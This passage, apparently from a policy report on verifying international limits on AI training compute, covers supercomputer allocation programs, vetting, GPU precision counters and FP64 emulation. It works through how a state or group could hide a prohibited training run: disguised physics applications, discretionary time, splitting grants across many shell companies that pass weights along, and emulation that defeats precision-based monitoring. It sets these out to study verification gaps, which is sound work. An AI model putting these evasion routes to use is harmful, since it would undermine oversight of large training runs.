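| Model | Neural network that predicts energies and forces; 20 million parameters |
| Starting model | None; training starts from random weights |
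| Training data | 5 million structures of about 100 atoms each, of which 500,000 come from this project and the rest from a public database; 50 passes; no text or computer code |
| Planned computation | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the final model; at most 2.5 × 10²¹ for all training, including trials |
| Weights | One 80-megabyte file, on project storage at Argonne until the paper appears, then in a public repository |
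| Job label | The same label on every training job |
| Changes | The team will report within seven days any new starting model, any new type of data, or an increase of more than 20% in parameters or training hours |

To estimate the FLOP, the group has to adapt the rule for language models, because this kind of network uses its weights once for each pair of neighboring atoms. Fifty passes over 5 million structures of 100 atoms make 25 billion atoms. If each atom has about 40 neighbors, the network processes 10¹² pairs:

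6 × (20 × 10⁶) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Training the model on forces as well as energies roughly doubles the compute, to 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. At 5% of peak speed, the final run would take about 270 node-hours, and the rest of the 2,500 node-hours would go to trials with different settings. Under the MIRI draft, the trials would count toward the total.

An inspector would need to check the entries marked "no training" more closely than the declared training. Even at 40% of peak, the 2,500 node-hours of declared training could supply only 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, slightly above MIRI's monitoring limit and far below its prohibition limit. At the same rate, the other 597,500 node-hours could supply 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

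### Peer review as a check

Applications have some value as evidence because scientists wrote many of them before any training limit existed. INCITE is more than 20 years old, and applicants in its early years had no reason to disguise language model training as physics research. An inspector could compare a group's new request with its old ones and ask about any changes in software, staff or storage. This advantage will fade once an agreement is in force and applicants know that inspectors read their applications.

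A false application would also involve many people. One particle physics award for 2026, with 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier, lists 16 investigators at ten institutions, including one in Germany. Any of them might notice that much of the time had produced no physics. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for verification, and inspectors can use a list of investigators to decide whom to interview. Short lists are less useful for this. The sheet for a nuclear physics award with more than 2 million node-hours lists only one person, although others presumably do some of the work.

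Scientists who lied on an allocation application would risk their careers. A group that missed its milestones could lose its renewal, and in the United States a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. These penalties would deter a researcher acting alone much more than one acting on a government's orders.

INCITE's reviewers judge whether the requested hours are reasonable, which limits how much a group can exaggerate its needs. However, the 138,000 Aurora node-hours needed for 10²⁴ FLOP are 23% of the battery group's request but only 7% of a 2-million-hour award. A reviewer might question a 23% excess, but few could estimate the node-hours a new simulation needs well enough to notice a 7% excess. Peer review is therefore least likely to catch a prohibited run in the largest awards.

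Reviewers also have no reason to object to AI training itself. A panel that saw a plan to train a large model for materials research would ask whether it was good science, and might rank it highly. EuroHPC has reviewed some GPU projects more lightly than its traditional ones. In 2024, EuroHPC JU described a route with no panel meetings, in which every proposal that scored above a threshold received a fixed amount of GPU time.

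Even an honest application can go out of date. The INCITE announcement named a researcher at Qubit Pharmaceuticals as the recipient of the RNA award, while the later sheet names a professor at Sorbonne University and omits the first researcher. The project probably just changed leaders, but an inspector would want to know who is responsible. Research plans also change for good reasons, such as when a method fails or a better one appears. INCITE may not learn of the change until the next quarterly report, but a tenth of Aurora could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days. The sample declaration therefore requires notice within a week.

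### Time awarded without full review

INCITE and ALCC together leave at least 10% of the time on Frontier and Aurora for the centers' directors to award. Directors use it to help new users test their software and to respond to urgent needs. Researchers can apply at any time of year, and the center decides without an outside panel. At 40% of peak, a tenth of Aurora's annual computing time could supply 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times the compute used to train the Swiss model Apertus.

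EuroHPC also has quick routes. Its Development Access awards go up to 4,500 node-hours, and applicants hear back about two weeks after a monthly deadline. On nodes with four H100s, the maximum award is enough for 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice MIRI's monitoring limit. A group could also win several such awards under different names.

In Europe, EuroHPC's governing board can approve larger exceptions. An access policy presented by EuroHPC JU (2021) lets the board grant a small percentage of time without a call, for strategic European initiatives and emergencies. In October 2026, EuroHPC JU's *Documents* listed a decision on time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet in detail. Some strategic time is explicitly for AI. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* offered developers of large AI models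 up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. On JUPITER alone, 2.5% would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Apertus used. A verifier can easily find awards of this kind because the organizers advertise them, but a director's grant to a visiting researcher may leave only an entry in the center's accounts.

Requiring the one-page declaration for discretionary time would close much of this gap, since the page does not depend on peer review. A center responding to an epidemic or a nuclear accident could start the jobs first and file the page a few days later.

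### When the state runs the program

The Department of Energy makes the final decision in both of its competitions. The managers of its laboratories choose the INCITE winners, and for ALCC the department weighs its own priorities alongside the reviewers' comments. If the US government wanted to hide a training run, it could let the reviewers approve a genuine climate project and then order the center to run the training jobs under that project's name. The application would be accurate as far as its authors knew, and the government would not have to deceive or corrupt the reviewers, who would never see the machine's job records. Any other government with a national supercomputer could do the same.

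EuroHPC's applications are somewhat harder for one government to manipulate, because the reviewers come from many countries and a multinational board approves the awards. But this applies only to the EU's share of each machine. The countries that paid for the rest allocate it under national rules, and each center's staff work for a national institution in either case.

A verifier that receives a copy of each declaration before the jobs start could at least prevent a government from rewriting its records later. The center would then be committed to a stated purpose, model size and number of training hours, which inspectors could check against measurements of the jobs. Public AI computing programs check who applicants are as well as what they plan to do, so access to their records could give inspectors a second set to compare.

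## Who may use public AI computing programs

Several governments run programs that give researchers and companies free computing time for AI. These programs include the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, EuroHPC's AI Factories, and the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR). Many applicants say they want to train a model, so the programs' records could help a verifier learn who is training what on public machines. The programs also admit startups, which have more reason than universities to keep a model private.

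### NAIRR after the pilot

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. It pools machines, data and models from federal agencies and technology companies, and by NSF's count it has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NAIRR is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. According to SDSC (2026), NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will manage NAIRR's portal and coordinate the organizations that supply the machines.

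At the start of 2026, every NAIRR Pilot project had to involve AI, and all users had to work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a presentation by Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026). Only a few resources required US citizenship. The *NAIRR Program* page from Argonne's computing center (ALCF) lists universities, nonprofits, government agencies and startups as eligible. Small businesses needed a federal grant to apply, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

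NAIRR has four tracks. A Start-Up project gets one machine for up to three months, and reviewers decide on the application within two weeks. A Research project lasts up to a year and needs a proposal of less than three pages. At least two reviewers read the proposal, and the applicant hears back within three months. The Classroom track serves university courses, and Deep Partnerships pair researchers with companies that want to collaborate.

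The amount of computing time depends on the machine. A committee with a member from every provider matches each successful proposal to a resource and may change the amount. The largest H100-class machine on the list is Vista in Texas, with 608 GH200s. A project using all of Vista at 40% of peak would need 48 days to reach the MIRI draft's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Private partners can add a lot of computing time. One pledged a million GPU-hours during the pilot, which would supply 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s.

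NAIRR has the strictest publication rule of the three programs. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells applicants that all results must be open and publishable, and that teams must make everything the project produces public "to the extent possible". That qualifier might let a team withhold a model's weights. Teams send short updates after one and six months and a three-page report at the end, and NAIRR puts the lead researcher's name and allocation on its website.

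### EuroHPC AI Factories

An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time to go to companies' innovation projects and up to 25% to AI projects in science.

Companies can apply through three tracks. Playground is for beginners with small needs. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), applicants don't compete with each other, and checking their eligibility and technical fit takes at most two working days. Fast Lane is for experienced users, who can request up to 50,000 GPU-hours over a maximum of three months. In *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days. Larger requests go through the Large Scale track, where a panel of experts chooses among applicants and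 access lasts up to a year.

Scientists apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). After technical and peer review, winners get six months of access, starting within a month of a cut-off date. Most of the 2026 cut-offs are two months apart, so a group that narrowly misses one may wait three months for access. Projects that already have EU research funding and companies that have won certain EU innovation awards skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue.

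Eligibility depends on where applicants live or where their organization is established. For the older machines, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists eligible countries outside the EU, including Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Small and medium-sized AI companies pay nothing, while LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* lists paid commercial access for other industrial users. Users generally agree to acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, take part in events and submit a final report. These duties don't include publishing the model, so a startup could train one on public machines and keep the weights.

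### The UK's AI Research Resource

AIRR consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* requires all projects to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes to computing time. Gateway offers any UK researcher up to 10,000 GPU-hours. Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours to develop products not yet on the market. AI Open Access is for large projects in fields such as fusion, materials and medicine.

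UKRI, the public body that funds British research, closed its most recent Open Access call in July 2026. The *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI. Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals, and UKRI reserved the right to choose partly at random among the strong ones. The application form includes a list of every team member who will use the machine and an unscored section on "trusted research and innovation", the British term for protecting research from hostile states and unlawful exports.

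Under British subsidy law, a small company that is developing a product can receive computing time worth at most 45% of its project's eligible costs and must pay the rest itself. To receive £3 million of computing time, the company would have to pay about £3.7 million in other eligible costs, such as salaries. This would make it harder to win a large grant through a company that exists only on paper.

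### Fast tracks and slow review

The table compares the main tracks. The FLOP figures assume H100-class chips at 40% of peak.

| Track | Who can apply | Maximum GPU-hours | Duration | Decision | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Start-Up | US-based researchers | Depends on machine | Up to 3 months | Within 2 weeks | Varies |
| NAIRR Research | US-based researchers | Depends on machine | Up to 12 months | Within 3 months | Varies |
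| EuroHPC Playground | Small companies, beginners | Depends on machine | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Varies |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small companies | 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | 7 × 10²² |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Scientists, public bodies | Depends on machine | 6 months | Start within a month of cut-off | Varies |
| UK Gateway | UK-based researchers | 10,000 | 3 months | Rolling | 1.4 × 10²² |
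| UK Rapid Access | Small UK companies | 20,000 | 3 months | Rolling | 2.8 × 10²² |
| UK AI Open Access | UK-based researchers and developers | 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | After a fixed deadline | 2 × 10²⁴ |

Even the smallest British grant could support a run above MIRI's monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP. A startup can get five times as much compute from EuroHPC within a week, while a physicist may wait four to six months for one of its large science awards.

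A quick decision makes sense for a startup that might run out of money before a panel meets, but it gives a verifier less time to find out who is behind the application. In four working days, staff can confirm that a company exists and is small enough to qualify, but they may struggle to trace its owners through several countries. A longer scientific review doesn't necessarily solve this, because reviewers use the time to assess the quality of the research.

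A state could exploit the fast track by setting up several companies. Fourteen companies with 50,000 GPU-hours each would have 700,000 in total, almost exactly enough to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP if each company continued from the weights the last one saved. Each application would look like an ordinary medium-sized project.

### What the largest grant could train

The British call had the largest fixed maximum of these tracks. The full 1.4 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak would give:

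1.4 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a university group wins that amount for a year to build an AI model for materials research. The group could instead use the grant to train a language model with 22 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as the Swiss team used for Apertus. The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run more than half that size. The group could exceed the limit even at 21% of peak, the average for Apertus including interruptions, because the grant would still supply slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

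Other users might not notice the group's usage. UKRI sets quotas so that no project crowds out the rest, and if the group spread its hours evenly over the year, it would use 160 chips at a time, about 3% of Isambard-AI. The call also didn't limit the number of applications from one organization. The call's total budget of 8 million GPU-hours could supply 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Rules for the gigafactories

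The EU's next machines, the AI gigafactories, will be much larger and are meant for larger models. Interface's policy brief *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) judges that the existing AI Factories can support research on medium-sized models but not commercial AI across the EU at scale. In July 2026, EuroHPC called for tenders to build up to seven gigafactories, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) names frontier training as one of their uses. The deadline for one part of the tender passed on December 3, and EuroHPC has extended the other to February 4, 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Operations should begin within 18 months of selection.

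Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI Factories. EuroHPC expected the largest AI Factories to have about 25,000 each, which implies a minimum of 75,000 to 100,000 for a gigafactory.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* sets the access rules. The EU can pay for up to 17% of the computing equipment and receives the same share of the machine's time. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, and a consortium of companies and other partners covers the rest. The EU's time is open to users in member states and associated countries. It is free for public bodies, and for small and growing companies that use it for their own innovation. EuroHPC may also hold a competition to choose European projects that build open frontier models and give them free time.

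An agreement with low training limits would conflict directly with that last provision. If a gigafactory had 100,000 chips only as fast as H100s, the EU's 17% could supply 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, which exceeds the prohibition limits of both MIRI and Al Ramiah and colleagues. The EU has already sought a very large model on its existing machines through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, required applicants to show experience with models of at least 400 billion parameters.

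The regulation also requires advance approval for any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests. A body of officials from the European Commission and the states that fund the site decides whether to grant it. Every January, the site's operator must submit an audit report and data on how users used the EU's share of computing time. That report would help a verifier, but it need not cover the hours the consortium sells to its own customers, which could be two-thirds of the total.

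### What vetting can establish

Vetting gives an inspector a list of the people and institutions allowed to use a machine. The inspector can compare it with the scheduler's records and ask about any account that has no matching award. After a violation, the inspector would know from the list whom to question. Vetting also lets a program refuse applicants, such as a company that is under sanctions or won't name its owners.

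A list of users doesn't show what their jobs compute, and a materials scientist who has passed every check could still train a language model. Someone can also lend an account to a colleague, and a company can change owners after it receives a grant.

Export-control laws restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and US law can treat showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Dahan and colleagues therefore ask NAIRR applicants to disclose any export-controlled code or data, and some federal facilities also require applicants to state team members' citizenship. These checks help a center keep controlled material from people who may not receive it, but they are not meant to limit training. A center can learn little from the answers about the size of a training run, which might use only public text and software.

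These checks also protect the host country from outsiders, but parties to an international agreement mainly need protection from each other's governments. A government hiding a run on its own supercomputer would probably choose its own citizens at a trusted institution, who would pass a nationality check more easily than anyone else. UKRI also reserves the right to pause ordinary projects on AIRR for "urgent national requirements". An inspector would need to know who used the machine during such a pause and what they used it for.

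### Customer checks for cloud providers

Cloud companies face a similar problem, since they rent chips to customers whose programs they don't normally inspect. Heim and colleagues propose that these companies help governments by securing models against theft, keeping records of computing use, verifying who customers are and what they do, and cutting off those who break the rules. They compare this to banks' duty to verify customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 sought to have cloud companies check the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues would extend such checks to domestic customers who use computing at frontier scale.

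Public programs collect more information about a user's plans than cloud companies do, because a cloud customer can rent chips without explaining a research project. Cloud companies have better financial evidence, since they know who pays the bill and can sometimes trace a payment to an owner the customer did not mention. Free computing time leaves no payment to trace, although British subsidy rules partly make up for this by requiring companies to account for their other costs.

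The cloud proposal also focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the largest British grant would cost about $3 million to $4 million. A check designed for frontier companies would therefore miss a run that the MIRI draft prohibits.

Besides identity checks, the proposal uses technical data that providers largely already hold. Heim and colleagues also want the rules to apply when a company runs AI jobs in its own data centers, so that it cannot avoid them by calling the work internal. The rules would also need to cover a national laboratory that trains models on its own supercomputer.

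### Small institutions and foreign researchers

Tighter vetting could shut out people these programs were set up to help. A large university has lawyers and export-control staff who can complete a long security form, but a small college may have only one researcher, who also teaches four courses. NAIRR promises access regardless of an institution's size, and a long form would undermine that promise even if the eligibility rules stayed the same. Nationality checks would also exclude many graduate students, who often do the programming.

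There is already pressure to restrict foreign access for reasons other than arms control. EAIF (2026), a European AI industry group, wants the gigafactories to reserve capacity for European organizations and require prior approval for everyone else. Its main concern is the market power of American cloud companies. Governments could use a nationality test in an arms-control agreement to justify restrictions they wanted anyway.

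A fairer approach would increase an applicant's duties with the size of the grant. The UK's earlier Innovator route did something similar. UKRI expected applicants to have used a small Gateway award first, and otherwise treated the first month as a trial. It released the full hours only once the project had proved feasible at scale. A verifier could use this arrangement to compare the first jobs with the declaration before the center releases the remaining hours.

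The duties could change at the MIRI limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which take about 7,000 and 700,000 GPU-hours on H100-class chips at 40% of peak. Below 7,000 GPU-hours, a program might ask only for names and an institution. That would cover NAIRR's example of a course for 150 students, whose final projects need 3,000 GPU-hours. From 7,000 to 700,000, applicants would also submit the one-page declaration, and companies would name their owners. Above 700,000, the verifier would receive the declaration in advance, and the center would release the hours in stages.

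The program would have to add together all grants to the same owner and all grants used to train the same model. Otherwise, the fourteen companies in the earlier example would each stay in the middle tier. The strictest duties would still affect few projects. The British budget of 8 million GPU-hours could have covered at most 11 grants above 700,000.

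## Numerical precision as a sign of AI training

An inspector can learn who ran a job from awards and identity checks, but has to measure something to learn what the job computed. Numerical precision is an obvious thing to measure. Simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers (FP64), AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and an AI chip has separate circuits for the different formats. An inspector who could see which circuits were busy used to have a good idea of what kind of work was running. This sign is becoming less reliable because some chipmakers are cutting back their FP64 circuits and scientists are learning to do without them.

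### Why simulations use long numbers

A computer rounds every result to the nearest number it can store, and these small errors can add up over a long simulation. Suppose a climate model stores an air temperature of 15 °C, and each time step should warm the air by 0.001 °C. In FP16, the next number above 15 is about 15.008, so the program rounds 15.001 back down to 15 at every step. After a hundred steps, the stored temperature is still 15 °C when it should be 15.1 °C. In FP64, the next number above 15 is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ away, so the total rounding error is tiny even after five million steps.

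AI training has a similar problem in the weight update, where a tiny correction can be lost to rounding when the program adds it to a much larger weight. Developers commonly solve this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for that step. They can still do the matrix multiplications in 16 or 8 bits because the corrections are already noisy.

### What the chip's counters show

NVIDIA's chips have counters that record how often each type of arithmetic unit is in use, and the company's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager, reads them while jobs run. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists separate counters for the ordinary FP64, FP32 and FP16 units and for the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction and do most of the computation in AI training. Other counters split tensor-core activity into integer, half-precision and double-precision work. According to NVIDIA's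 *Profiling*, each reading is an average over an interval, one second by default.

The table gives rough estimates of what an inspector would read for two well-tuned programs on H100s, as a share of clock cycles.

| Counter | Climate model in FP64 | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 units | 10–30% | Near 0 |
| FP32 units (the counter includes integer work) | 5–20% | 5–20% |
| FP16 units outside the tensor cores | Near 0 | Near 0 |
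| Tensor cores | Near 0 | 30–50% |

The climate model's FP64 reading is well below 100% because the program spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The FP16 row could mislead an inspector because its counter leaves out the tensor cores, so it stays near zero even while a language model trains in FP16.

Some science centers already collect these readings. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) used them to study 75,703 GPU jobs on Perlmutter, a Department of Energy supercomputer in California. The center samples the counters every 10 seconds, and users cannot change the rate. About two-thirds of the floating-point operations in Perlmutter's scientific work have been FP64 and one-third FP32. FP16 has been rare, so a large language-model run would have stood out.

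Software can sort the readings. KempnerPulse, a dashboard from Harvard's Kempner Institute, assigns each GPU to one of 12 categories, described in the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. It labels a chip "tensor-heavy compute" if its tensor cores are active at least half the time and its processors as a whole at least 60% of the time. A chip that fits neither of the two tensor categories can be labeled "FP64 / HPC compute" (HPC is high-performance computing) if its FP64 reading is 20% or more.

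The tensor reading also tightens the upper limit on a job's size. Suppose a job runs for a day on 1,000 H100s. If the tensor cores average 40% activity in FP16, the job could have performed about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP of training, which is above the MIRI draft's monitoring limit of 10²². At 1%, the figure is only 8.5 × 10²⁰. The inspector doesn't need to know the program's purpose for this calculation. Some counters also keep running totals, so one reading before the job and one after could be enough.

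The counters have limits that an inspector would need to allow for. Only an administrator can read them, so the evidence passes through the center's own staff. Programmers sometimes have to pause the monitoring to use other diagnostic tools, which leaves the readings blank for every GPU on the node. On some chips, such as NVIDIA's older T4, the software can't read the FP64 and tensor counters at the same time and has to alternate between them. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a second interface, available on NVIDIA GPUs since the H100's generation. It also gives the mix of integer, FP64, FP32 and FP16 instructions, so an inspector could compare readings from the two interfaces.

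### Limiting a machine to high precision

An agreement could go further and prevent an exempt machine from doing fast low-precision arithmetic. Article VII.4(c) of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let its Technical Body restrict the precision of chip operations "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads." The draft doesn't specify how. One possibility is a firmware lock, removable only by the manufacturer, that disables low-precision formats.

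NVIDIA rates the H100's tensor cores at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 67 trillion in FP64. Training entirely in FP64 would therefore be slower by a factor of:

989 ÷ 67 ≈ 15

At 40% of peak, 10,000 H100s would need 43 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of just under three days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 14 months instead of one. The longer run times would give inspectors much more time to notice a prohibited run, although a patient government could still finish it.

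The restriction would have to cover every short format. TF32, a 19-bit format for AI, runs at half the speed of FP16, so leaving it available would cut the slowdown from 15-fold to twofold. A developer might also recover some speed by packing two 8-bit integers into each 64-bit number, so that one multiplication gives two products.

On other chips, the slowdown from using FP64 can be much smaller. The AMD MI250X, which powers Frontier, is only about four times faster in FP16 than in FP64. If inspectors limited Frontier to FP64, it could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days.

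### Weather and climate models with shorter numbers

A ban on short formats would also hurt some scientists, because many of their programs don't need FP64. In 2021, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its main forecasting model to FP32, which keeps about seven digits, and left only a few sensitive calculations in FP64. This cut the model's running time by roughly 40%. The center used the time saved to increase the number of atmospheric layers from 91 to 137 in its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The added layers helped more than the extra digits had, because errors in the observations are far larger than rounding errors in FP32.

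Lower precision is harder to use in climate simulations because they run for so much longer, but programmers can work around the lost warming in the earlier example. Each time the program rounds 15.001 down to 15, it saves the missing 0.001 in a second variable and adds it back at the next step. After four steps the saved amount is 0.004, just enough to raise the stored temperature to 15.008. Using a similar method, researchers ran a simple model of ocean circulation in FP16 almost four times as fast as in FP64, on the type of processor used in Fugaku. Others have run simplified atmosphere models in 16 bits by rounding randomly up or down, so that the errors tend to cancel.

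Scientific models that run in FP32 or FP16 leave the FP64 units almost idle, so an inspector can't treat low FP64 use as a sign of AI training. Tensor-core use still helps distinguish the two, because most of these models run on the ordinary FP32 or FP16 units and barely use the tensor cores. FP64 emulation removes that difference too, by running double-precision calculations on the tensor cores.

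### The Ozaki scheme

FP64 emulation means computing 64-bit results from many low-precision operations on the units built for AI. The leading method is the Ozaki scheme, which the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, describes three steps:

1. Slicing: the program splits each long number into several short ones.
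2. Computation: it multiplies every slice of the first number by every slice of the second, on the low-precision units.
3. Accumulation: it shifts each product to its proper place and adds them all up.

This is long multiplication as children learn it at school. Suppose a chip can only multiply two-digit numbers, and the program needs 1,234 × 5,678. It slices the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, and the chip does four short multiplications:

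12 × 56 = 672

12 × 78 = 936

34 × 56 = 1,904

34 × 78 = 2,652

The program then recombines the products:

672 × 10,000 + (936 + 1,904) × 100 + 2,652 = 7,006,652

The result is exact, although no single multiplication involved more than two digits on either side.

Scientific programs apply the scheme to whole matrices, splitting each FP64 matrix into a stack of low-precision matrices. The tensor cores then multiply every matrix in one stack by every matrix in the other. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, often thousands. The slices must be short enough for the tensor core to hold the whole sum without rounding, so larger matrices may need more, shorter slices.

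The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of slices. With FP8 units, Mukunoki's method needs 11 slices per matrix at all common matrix sizes, so it replaces each FP64 matrix multiplication with 121 low-precision ones. With FP16 units, it needs 49 multiplications for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns and 81 for those with 16,384. FP8 arithmetic is 256 times faster than FP64 on the gaming card that Mukunoki used, which can make up for the extra multiplications. The errors were no larger than those of ordinary FP64 multiplication. On small matrices, however, the emulation was much slower than the card's own FP64 units.

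Mukunoki also replaced the remaining FP64 operations, normally needed in the first and last steps, with integer arithmetic, which slowed the program only modestly. A matrix calculation can therefore reach full FP64 accuracy while the FP64 counter reads zero and the tensor cores are busy with FP8 operations. KempnerPulse would put such a calculation in the same category as language-model training.

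### Multiplying with remainders

A second version of the scheme, which Ozaki and two colleagues published in 2025, needs fewer multiplications. It uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 17 by 23, the program first finds the remainder of each number after division by 7, 8 and 9, then multiplies the matching remainders:

| Divide by | Remainder of 17 | Remainder of 23 | Product | Remainder of the product |
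|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 40 | 4 |

The only number from 0 to 503 that leaves remainders of 6, 7 and 4 when divided by 7, 8 and 9 is 391, which is 17 × 23. The range ends at 503 because 7 × 8 × 9 = 504. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a unique answer below the product of the divisors, as long as no two divisors share a factor greater than 1. For larger numbers, the program adds more divisors.

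Each new divisor adds a fixed number of multiplications, so the total grows linearly rather than quadratically. In *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026) built both versions on 4-bit units. The slicing version took 225 low-precision multiplications, and the remainder version, with 19 divisors, took 75.

Scientists can already use emulation without writing the code themselves. In October 2025, NVIDIA added it to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, which many scientific programs call. It had already added emulated FP32. According to Bayraktar (2025), that method uses nine multiplications in BF16, the 16-bit format that AI developers now prefer, and NVIDIA has tested it in weather, quantum-circuit and materials simulations.

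### FP64 speeds on recent chips

Emulation has become attractive because FP64 hardware has stagnated while low-precision hardware has improved. Hayashi and colleagues write that NVIDIA cut the FP64 units on its B300, a 2025 chip, by more than 90% from the previous generation. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN center that operates Fugaku, calculates how fast emulation could run on such chips. In his model, the remainder version needs 37 FP8 operations for each FP64 operation, so emulated FP64 can run no faster than the chip's peak FP8 speed divided by 37.

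The table shows peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The last column shows the slowdown a developer would face if inspectors limited the chip to native FP64, meaning FP64 run on the chip's own 64-bit units.

| Chip | FP16 | Native FP64 | Emulated FP64 (ceiling in Matsuoka's model) | Training slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 989 | 67 | 53 | 15 times |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 40 | 135 | 60 times |
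| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 2,500 | 1.2 | 135 | 2,000 times |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 33 | 473 | 120 times |
| AMD MI430X (announced) | Not published | Over 200 | Not published | Unknown |

These are theoretical figures. For Rubin, NVIDIA gives about 200 trillion operations per second with emulation, less than half of the model's ceiling. Matsuoka attributes the gap to the time needed to split the numbers, and expects large matrix multiplications to reach about 235 trillion. On the H100, FP8 emulation would be slower than the native units, which helps explain why few scientists needed it in 2022.

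In May, by contrast, AMD (2026) projected more than 200 trillion native FP64 operations per second for the MI430X, over six times Rubin's figure. heise online's *Back to basics* reports that AMD has to make separate processor dies for the MI430X, while a sister chip, the MI455X, is designed mainly for AI. Supercomputers in Germany, France and the United States will use the MI430X.

The MI430X still has AI units, though fewer than the MI455X, so inspectors could not tell from the model number alone whether a machine is used for simulation or AI training. AMD expects the American machine, Discovery, to do both, including AI training at large scale.

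A precision restriction written for the H100 would suit neither of these designs. On a B300 machine, it would make training impractical, but it would also ban emulation and leave scientists with less than a fiftieth of an H100's FP64 speed. On an MI430X machine, scientists would lose little, but the native FP64 units are fast enough to train with. Heise online estimates that 5,000 of these chips could perform 10¹⁸ FP64 operations per second. Limited to FP64 and running at 40% of that peak, they could reach MIRI's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

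### The dispute over accuracy

How much scientific computing moves to emulation depends partly on whether scientists trust it. TechBriefly reports that NVIDIA and AMD, which both have hardware to sell, disagree about how well it works. Dan Ernst, who heads supercomputing products at NVIDIA, said that studies with partners found emulation at least as accurate as FP64 tensor hardware. Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow, replied that emulation does well in some benchmarks but that it is "not obvious" it does so in real physical simulations.

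Malaya worries most about ill-conditioned problems, in which a tiny error in the input produces a large error in the answer. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1 and y = 1. If a rounding error changes 2.0001 to 2.0002, the solution becomes x = 0 and y = 2. Malaya expects this trouble in materials science and combustion codes, among others.

Emulation can lose digits when a matrix mixes very large and very small numbers. Hayashi and colleagues explain that all the entries in a row share one scale, which the program sets by the largest entry. If a row contains both 1 and 10⁻¹², a scale with 16 digits leaves only about four for the small entry. More slices would recover the missing digits, and NVIDIA's library can set the number of slices automatically, but each extra slice takes time. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*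 describes a project to find out when emulation is safe and when its overhead is too large. It cites speedups of up to 13.2 times on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

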